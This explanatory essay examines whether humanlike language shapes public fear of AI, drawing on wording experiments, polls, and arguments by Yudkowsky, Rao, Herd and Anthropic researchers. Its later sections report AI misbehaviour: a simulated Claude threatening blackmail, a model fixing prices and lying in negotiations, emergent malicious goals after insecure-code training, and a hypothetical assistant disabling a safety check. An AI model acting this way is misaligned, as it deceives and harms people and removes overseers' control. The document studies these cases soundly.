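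To make a text less humanlike, the researchers replaced verbs that people associate with human activity, such as "craft", with plainer ones, such as "produce". They also reworded sentences so that AI was no longer performing the action. "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". To make a text more humanlike, they did the reverse.

The questions covered five subjects that often come up in public debate:

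- whether the user, the developer or the AI itself is most responsible when AI causes harm
- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will equal or replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers
- how far testing can make AI safe
- whether AI has a good or bad effect on society

For each subject, the researchers calculated how much people's answers had changed, then compared that change between the two versions. Some subjects had several measures, so there were 13 outcomes in all.

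### What a Bayes factor measures

An ordinary significance test cannot establish that something has no effect, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence either for an effect or for its absence.

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that human terms make no difference and that they make some difference, probably a modest one. A factor of 8 in favour of no difference means that the data were eight times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The researchers treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

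The table gives one result for each subject, with the articles on language models and recommendation systems combined.

| Outcome | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI itself | 7.32 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 |
| Replacement of human workers (combined measure) | 9.17 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 7.96 |
| Effect on society | 8.21 |

If someone initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely, the result for AI's effect on society should lead them to put the probability of no effect at 8.21 ÷ (8.21 + 1), or about 89%. That is fairly good evidence but leaves room for doubt. The evidence for no effect was at least moderate for 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive, with a factor of 1.78, for whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

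The evidence is weaker for language models alone, where only seven of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect. The result for the question about losing control, the outcome closest to perceived threat, was inconclusive, with a factor of 1.94. Compared with their earlier answers, people who read the humanlike text ended up about 0.12 points more worried on a five-point scale than those who read the plain one. For recommendation systems, the difference was about 0.06 points in the opposite direction. The combined result for loss of control therefore averages two small differences that partly cancel out, and it remains unclear from the data whether human terms affect the two technologies differently.

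A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues took 12.5% of the scale's width, or half a point on a five-point scale, as the typical size of a small but meaningful effect. On that assumption, the factor for language models' effect on society was 6.64 in favour of no effect. If they had expected effects half as large, the same answers would have given a factor of 3.43. The experiment is therefore better evidence against sizeable effects than against slight ones. In the first Corion experiment, autonomy changed perceived harm by about 8% of the scale's width, which is less than the 12.5% Hou and colleagues assumed.

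### A text about danger

To check that reading could change people's minds in a single session, the researchers gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI. These included an overview of catastrophic risks and a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and warned about the technology. Another article described a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

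Among people who read these articles, the average opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as probable if the articles had changed opinions as if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, this ratio, called the Bayes factor, was 36.87. In the four other groups, both averages rose slightly.

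The result for loss of control was officially inconclusive, possibly because the questions changed. Before reading, participants rated statements that are easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they rated more extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect with harder statements, but by only 0.14 points among those who had read about danger, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. The articles about danger may well have made readers more worried about losing control, but the researchers tested only the change within that group, not the difference between groups.

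It is unclear whether the articles about danger made people use more human terms themselves. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human terms in their descriptions. The count rose after the articles about danger. The researchers call the evidence for this "strong", but the Bayes factor was only 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of about 73% that the increase was real. The second picture also showed a different conversation, which may have prompted more human terms.

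The frightening articles about danger differed from the others in their facts, examples and attitude to AI, as well as in their words. They changed opinions, but this does not prove that the method could detect a subtle effect of vocabulary.

### Abilities and vocabulary

The Corion experiments and the wording experiment are compatible because they changed different things. Pauketat and colleagues gave readers information about what an assistant could do, such as switch itself on and pick new goals, which matters for judging how controllable a machine is. Hou and colleagues kept the information the same and changed only the vocabulary.

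The fourth Corion experiment supports this distinction. The descriptions in the earlier experiments included explicit labels for autonomy and sentience. In the fourth, the researchers removed these labels, so readers learned only what Corion did and felt. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, but by less than before.

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI agent "decided" to delete a company's files without permission. Replacing "decided to delete" with "deleted" would make the sentence less humanlike, but readers would still be alarmed that the agent acted without permission. A correction saying that an employee had ordered the deletion would change the story far more.

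Word choice can itself convey information. Saying that a system "decided" can suggest that nobody gave the order, and a reader who knows nothing else about the system may take the word as evidence of what it can do. Hou and colleagues' participants read several pages of explanation, so they had less need to guess from a verb. Human terms might therefore have more influence in a headline or a short post, which gives the reader little other information.

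It also isn't clear why the wording had so little effect. Corion's readers noticed the difference between versions, since they rated the autonomous one 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other 12. Hou and colleagues did not ask how much mind people saw in the systems they read about. The human terms may not have made AI seem more humanlike, or they may have done so without changing anyone's opinion of its dangers.

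The participants had also been reading and hearing about AI for years, and 89% had used a chatbot. If repeated exposure to human terms shapes opinion, it may have already shaped theirs, and half an hour with a plainer text would be unlikely to reverse that. Even the plain version kept technical names such as "deep learning". Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a single session cannot measure such slow effects. A small change in opinion could still matter if it affected millions of people.

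The critics also argue that it is inaccurate to say a system understands when it doesn't, which is a reason to avoid such descriptions whether or not they affect anyone's fears. But there is little experimental evidence so far that human terms are a major cause of public alarm about AI.

### How dangerous do people think AI is?

Americans were already worried about AI before they read any of these researchers' materials. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In an October 2026 poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

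The share of people who fear that AI could destroy humanity depends heavily on what the survey asks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let respondents name up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 16% included robots or AI. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%.

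These answers can all be sincere. A person may be concerned about a disaster they give a 5% chance, just as people insure their houses against fire. That person would say they are concerned about extinction but don't think it is likely. They could also leave AI out of their top three because nuclear war seems more probable. The name of the threat may matter too. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were very or somewhat concerned.

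People can also believe that AI is very dangerous without treating it as urgent. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. Similarly, Corion's readers saw more harm in an autonomous AI but did not become more supportive of bans.

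Support for bans can still be high when pollsters ask about a specific kind of AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% of US adults supported banning sentient AI and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. Some respondents may have wanted to ban sentient AI to prevent it from suffering, so the difference does not show that sentience frightened people more than intelligence did.

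Much of the worry about AI does not depend on seeing a mind in it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the university's poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. A criminal can use a mindless program, and an employer can replace workers with one. People can also worry about AI without thinking it will become cleverer than they are. In an October 2025 poll reported by Android Central, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.

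Fear has also grown unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% to 44%). If people had generally become more likely to see minds in machines, concern would probably have risen in both groups, and belief in AI sentience has not risen in that time. Politics and news coverage are more likely explanations, though the poll does not test them.

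### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Few people name a robot with a will of its own when pollsters ask what AI brings to mind, so the results on autonomy may not explain much of their worry. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories.

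| First technology that comes to mind | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| Internet and technology in general | 4% |
| Negative views of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |

The answers about robots and science fiction included films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Even if everyone who gave such an answer were worried, they would be a small minority of the 52% of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI.

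However, the first thing people think of when they hear "AI" may not be what they imagine when they think about danger. They may think of ChatGPT when they hear "AI" but of *The Terminator* when they hear "AI could end humanity", and Pew's question covers only the first case. People might also fear chatbots because they expect them to develop into something more independent, so a harmless first image would be a poor guide to how autonomous they think AI will become.

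## Which arguments about AI danger depend on imagining a human?

An argument about AI danger depends on imagining a human if it assumes a machine has a motive, limit or working pace only because people have one. Such arguments can make AI seem either more dangerous or safer. Writers on AI risk have found them among the public, their opponents and sometimes people on their own side.

### Predicting a mind by imagining oneself

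*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) is a well-known warning against arguments about AI danger that depend on imagining a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted it as a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was one of the first people to write at length about the danger.

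Yudkowsky argues that people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. This works because human brains are much alike, and every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human. People who apply the method to a machine still get a prediction, but they no longer have a reason to rely on it. The term "AI" also covers a wide range of possible designs, and Yudkowsky suggests that two of them might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia.

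He cites a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil as evidence that people do this without noticing. Participants said they believed God could be in more than one place at a time. But when they retold stories about God, they described him as in one place, doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They also described it too much like a person, though less so than the first group did with God. Some of this may be because it is easier to tell a story one event at a time.

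Yudkowsky's favourite example is the old science fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't ask whether an insect would. If someone objected, the artist might answer that an advanced alien would re-engineer itself to like soft skin. Yudkowsky replies that an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. The same reply applies to the claim that a very intelligent AI would come to value human life. Anyone who makes this claim needs to explain why the AI would change its values in that way, since intelligence alone doesn't explain it.

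### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky also argues that people measure intelligence on the wrong scale. They compare people with each other, so the gap between a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein looks enormous. He thinks both would fit into one small dot on a scale that starts with an amoeba. He also points out that human intelligence produced the gun, which people may overlook when they think of intelligence as something professors have and say it is no match for a gun.

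Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes his warning that an AI could seem to leap from stupidity to genius only because people judge it on a human scale. If the human range is as narrow as he thinks, steady progress could look sudden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse scores 10, a dull person 98 and Einstein 100, and that AI improves by one point a year. It would take 88 years to get from the mouse to the dull person and two more to reach Einstein. Anyone who calls everything below the human level "stupid" would see nearly a century of stupid machines and then a genius, although progress never sped up. If the dull person scored 55 instead, AI would take 45 years to cross the human range, and people would have decades of warning.

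AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI's future, has examined how long machines took to cross the human range on particular tasks. The table combines figures from AI Impacts (2020) and the project's *The range of human intelligence*.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 50 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur | World class | About 40 years |
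| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | More than 30 years |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

In board games, then, the range of human ability was not tiny. But the same progress can look slow or fast depending on where one starts measuring. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took twenty years to get from below the level of children with a heavy handicap to above any human. They took only six months to get from never having beaten a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol.

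Board games may also be a poor guide to general ability. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* argues that if many narrow skills each improve gradually and at different times, their combination probably won't improve much faster. It also acknowledges that hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms may drive progress in general AI.

Differences between people don't settle how quickly AI will improve either. The most productive scientists in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive, and AI Impacts takes such gaps as evidence that the human range of ability is wide compared with the range below it. Yet all human brains have nearly the same design, which might suggest that an engineer could get from one end of the human range to the other with little extra work. AI Impacts argues that neither fact is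 a good guide to the pace of AI progress. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, even if the machine was hard to design and is hard to improve. Harmful mutations could likewise produce large differences between people, even if minds are hard to build.

Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, though he added that the time was still a small part of AI's 75-year history. But the chapter's dot is about ability, and a small improvement can take a long time if it is hard to achieve.

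A more basic objection is that intelligence may not lie on one scale. AI Impacts concedes that nobody has a good general measure for comparing different kinds of mind. Recent AI is hard to place on Yudkowsky's line because a language model can be good at advanced mathematics and still miscount the letters in a word. If there are several scales, an AI can be far beyond Einstein on one and below an ordinary person on another, so there is no single moment when it reaches "human level".

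The objection weakens the forecast that all of an AI's abilities will jump suddenly together, but not the narrower point that human ability is neither a natural stopping point for AI nor a natural unit for measuring it. An AI also doesn't need every human ability to be dangerous. One that finds software flaws better than any person could do great damage even if it were very bad at running a meeting. Rating an AI on a single scale can therefore also make it seem safer than it is, because a low average may hide the one ability that makes it dangerous.

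### Picturing AI at human speed

People may make a similar mistake about speed if they picture an AI working at the pace of a person at a desk. The evidence for this mistake comes mostly from conversations, and the experiments on timescale bias don't show how fast people imagine AI to be.

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch says that in about 12 years of explaining AI risk, he has met people who ask for a story of how things could go wrong, think of a way to prevent that particular story, and conclude that there is no danger. He now often begins with a film of people slowed down so much that they hardly move. He then asks the listener to imagine AI systems acting 10 million times faster than humans for a year, which for them would be 10 million years. To such systems, people would seem about as active as plants.

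Critch has tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of whom saw the film. He thought those who saw it spent more time coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. This is one person's impression of his own conversations, and an inaccurate image can still persuade people.

The figure of 10 million is doubtful. A commenter suggests that it comes from dividing a processor's billion cycles per second by the roughly 100 times a brain cell can fire in that second. But a processor cycle is not equivalent to a thought, since a large language model needs billions of calculations for each token it writes. Another commenter considers a hundredfold advantage entirely plausible and thinks the argument still mostly works with that smaller figure.

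Faster thinking also doesn't speed up everything else. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for deliveries, experiments and other people. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the six months of thinking to about two days, but the project still takes six months. If waiting takes up only 5% of the year, the AI finishes in about three weeks. Machines also have physical limits. One commenter calculates that a drone moving 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times as much energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

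These limits matter less for work done entirely on computers, and an AI could get around some of them by doing many things at once. Commenters imagined one that held thousands of conversations in parallel and hired people for physical tasks. Someone picturing that AI will disagree about speed with someone picturing the drone, because they are thinking of different tasks.

Another commenter worried that Critch's comparison leads people to imagine a human, only faster. The comparison corrects the assumption that an AI would move at a human pace, but not the assumption that it would be like a person in other ways. A fast AI might divide the world into categories no person would use, and a film of slow people doesn't show that possibility.

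### Bad arguments for being afraid

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably kill everyone. But the essay on the book's website that discusses Kasparov and mechanomorphism rejects two arguments for that conclusion.

The first argument is that AIs will take revenge because people made them work hard without pay. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this anthropomorphism. In humans, vengefulness and a sense of fairness depend on particular brain circuits, and a machine can be highly intelligent without anything like them.

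The second is that an AI will carry out an order until it destroys humanity, never realizing that nobody wanted this. This wrongly pictures the AI as a mindless machine, like a runaway lawnmower. An AI that could predict events well enough to defeat humanity could also work out what its operators meant. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that it would understand their intentions but not care about them.

That reply applies only to very capable systems. A weaker AI can misunderstand an instruction and do damage, for example by deleting the wrong files. The lawnmower comparison is therefore reasonable for some accidents, but it poorly describes a machine that outwits everybody.

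People can make both mistakes at once. The machines in the film *The Matrix* are supposed to be coldly logical, like stereotypical machines, yet they react to human emotion with disgust, which is itself an emotion.

Yudkowsky's 2006 draft describes a related error he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Someone who reasons this way has not shown that the superintelligence would want to bake them. The same step is missing from "a superintelligence could wipe us out, so it will" and "a superintelligence could cure diseases, so it will".

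### Is superintelligence an inflated human?

The writer Venkatesh Rao makes an opposing charge in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay written when GPT-3 was among the best language models. He sees the fear of superintelligence as itself a projection. He defines hyperanthropomorphic projection as attributing to AI "super" versions of traits that people see in themselves and understand poorly, such as consciousness, intentions and general intelligence.

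Rao thinks people arrive at the fear by picking something measurable, such as how many moves ahead a program can plan in a game, and treating any increase in it as growth in intelligence as a whole. Then they assume that awareness and intentions are growing too, and end up imagining a being with superhuman versions of every human trait. He points out that a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead, further than most people can remember, but nobody considers it highly intelligent.

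Rao argues that talk of a machine's superhuman intentions makes sense only if the machine has experiences. He thinks a robot might develop them, because it has a body and a place in a coherent world, but he doubts that a model trained on a heap of internet text could. He accepts that AI poses ordinary engineering risks, such as faulty trading programs and more efficient weapons, but he considers a special problem of "aligning" AI about as likely to be real as ghosts.

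Yudkowsky had already offered a way to describe goals without mentioning feelings. He defines an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. When a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Starting from another street, the friend would have taken different turns to get there. Similarly, *If Anyone Builds It* argues that Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win at chess, although it had no passion for the game.

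This answers Rao's claim that only a machine with experiences could pose a special danger. Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not it had experiences. The same point also shows what is wrong with the bus timetable example. If a road is closed, the timetable stays the same and the bus doesn't arrive, whereas the friend takes another route. An observer can check whether a system keeps reaching the same result when something gets in its way without knowing what the system feels.

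The reply is less successful against Rao's complaint about extrapolation. Deep Blue overcame obstacles only on a chessboard. It could not have stopped anyone from unplugging it, because its program had no representation of being unplugged. The case for a special danger needs evidence of systems that pursue goals across many kinds of situations, which chess can't provide.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and was told to maximize profits. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. The researchers chose the goal and the business was imaginary, so the example doesn't show a machine with ambitions of its own. But the model did pursue a goal in a much more open setting than a chessboard, after training that began with the kind of text Rao thought too incoherent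 to support effective action. Whether it has experiences is unknown, but in a real business the people it lied to would have lost money whether it has them or not.

Describing AI as an optimization process also does not establish which target a given system will have. A reader of Rao's essay sharpened his charge, arguing that the imagined superintelligence has human persistence without human empathy, which is how people invent monsters. The same reader added that such an AI could still be a real danger. The optimization description shows that a machine could pursue a harmful goal without human feelings. Showing that one probably will requires an argument based on how developers train it.

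### Could the comparison improve people's judgement?

Some people who worry about AI want the public to compare it to humans more. Herd (2025) points out in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that humans have most of the properties that make advanced AI worrying. They understand their situation, pursue goals, solve problems and deceive each other, and they can be more dangerous when they are more capable. Someone who finds it hard to fear a computer program knows from experience that a clever person with different goals can be a threat.

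Herd holds this view only weakly and adds a condition. Most people are fairly harmless because social instincts restrain them, and he believes no existing AI has such instincts. Anyone who makes the comparison should therefore add that the machine lacks them. Otherwise people may conclude that a polite and helpful AI is as safe as a polite and helpful colleague.

He also expects AI assistants with better memories to seem more human while still making strange mistakes. He hopes this mixture will alarm people before the systems become truly dangerous, though he admits that encouraging such products could speed up AI development.

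A commenter objected that people already fall in love with chatbots or treat them as best friends, and that more humanlike ones could blind users to the danger. Herd replied that they would blind some people and alarm others. He thought the overall result was hard to predict but expected more evidence to bring the average person closer to the truth. The Corion experiments support both sides a little. People who read about an assistant with a will of its own saw slightly more harm in AI, but they also felt that AIs deserved more respect.

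People may also worry about the wrong thing. In the discussion of Critch's film, one commenter reported that policymakers who hear a quick argument about AI risk often suggest making the AI think like a human, while others suggest giving it a place on the team so that it won't feel the need to work against its operators. Those are sensible ways to deal with an unhappy employee. But if an AI causes harm because its goal ignores people's interests, giving it a place on the team won't help, and someone watching for signs of anger won't see any.

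Herd's comparison therefore works best for abilities. Humans deceive each other, which is a good reason to check whether an AI can. But the comparison is a poor guide to why an AI would deceive anyone, or to what would make it stop.

### When an AI has learned from people

Yudkowsky argues that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, but companies build only a few of the possible designs. Today's chatbots learn from human writing, which is a reason to compare them with people that doesn't apply to the chess computer Deep Blue.

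The persona selection model, an account by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, builds on earlier work by several other researchers. To predict the next word of a story, a language model has to keep track of what the characters want and believe, so in its first stage of training it learns to imitate a great variety of people and fictional characters. Developers then train it further by rewarding the answers they want from an assistant. On this account, the later training mainly picks out and refines one character, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it can be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model itself, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

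Their best evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code in answer to simple requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Insecure code has no obvious technical connection to such wishes, but a programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways. The broad change did not occur when the researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, in which case a person writing it would only be following instructions.

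Research on the inside of models supports the same conclusion. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that grew stronger after training of this kind, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting that pattern. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. These findings are better evidence for comparisons with people than a chatbot's fluency is, because developers deliberately train chatbots to converse. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, accepts that such training explains some of chatbots' humanlike behaviour.

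Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different conclusion from the same kind of training. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another essay on their book's website, uses the example of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't become drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she did. They argue that a model can likewise learn to predict angry or kind people without becoming angry or kind.

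Marks and colleagues also distinguish the character from the system that produces it, so the two accounts agree on more than they seem to. They disagree about whether the character or the system governs behaviour. If the actress always stays in character, knowing the character is enough to predict what she will do, whatever she feels, but if she has aims of her own, she might drop the role when it matters most.

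Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities range from a language model that is like a neutral machine, running a simulation with no goals of its own, to one that is an alien being wearing the Assistant as a mask. One experiment they describe counts against the simplest version of the neutral machine view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and help with poisoning a city's water. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The Assistant's preferences seemed to affect the text even though the user was the one speaking. In many variations of the test, the model usually showed no such preference before its later training.

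The comparison also has limits in everyday use, where chatbots make mistakes that hardly any educated person would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's failure to portray a competent person. That may be correct, but it makes their account harder to disprove, since almost any unhuman behaviour could count as a failed imitation of a human.

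Future training could make AI models less like humans. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Chess programs have learned to play very well this way without any human examples. Marks and colleagues noticed no loss of human likeness when developers greatly expanded this training in 2025, but they consider one possible. A reader commenting on *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong describes a rival account, in which more reinforcement learning gradually distorts the existing character instead of selecting a new one. If so, a comparison with humans that works for today's assistants could fail for later ones.

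The characters a model learns also include fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it gave the goal as "making paperclips", a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the training text made the resulting assistant behave worse. So a fear that began as a projection can become slightly more accurate if enough people write about it and a model learns from what they wrote.

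### Testing one claim

The claim that AI assistants will sabotage the companies that run them out of resentment at working without pay assumes a human trait. Resentment includes a belief that the work is unfair and a wish to get even. In people, both are connected with needs that a chatbot doesn't have, since it doesn't get tired or have rent to pay.

The next step is to look for support in how the system was trained and how it behaves. There is none for Deep Blue, but there is some for a language model, because its training text depicts many exploited workers and rebellious robots. Marks and colleagues warn that a model that portrays the Assistant as believing it has been forced into menial work may also portray the Assistant as resentful, which could lead to sabotage. The sabotage would be real even if nothing in the system felt resentment.

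The behaviour they report gives the claim less support. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 does not express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product, which is different from planning revenge. Researchers could test the claim directly by telling some copies of a model that they are doing unpaid drudgery and others that they have willingly accepted the work, then giving all of them the same chance to sabotage it. If both groups sabotaged it equally often, resentment would not be the explanation.

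The last step is to remove the resentment and check whether the conclusion still holds. The claim as stated fails, because resentment was its only reason for sabotage. The broader claim that an assistant might work against its company could still be true. An assistant told to finish a job quickly might switch off a safety check that slows it down, much as the simulated business manager lied to cut costs. But that is a different argument, which needs its own evidence about how assistants behave when a rule gets in their way.

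The two arguments also call for different precautions. If resentment is the problem, a company could treat its assistants better or train them on stories about machines that are content with their work. If the safety check is in the way, a contented assistant may switch it off too, so the company has to make sure that it can't.
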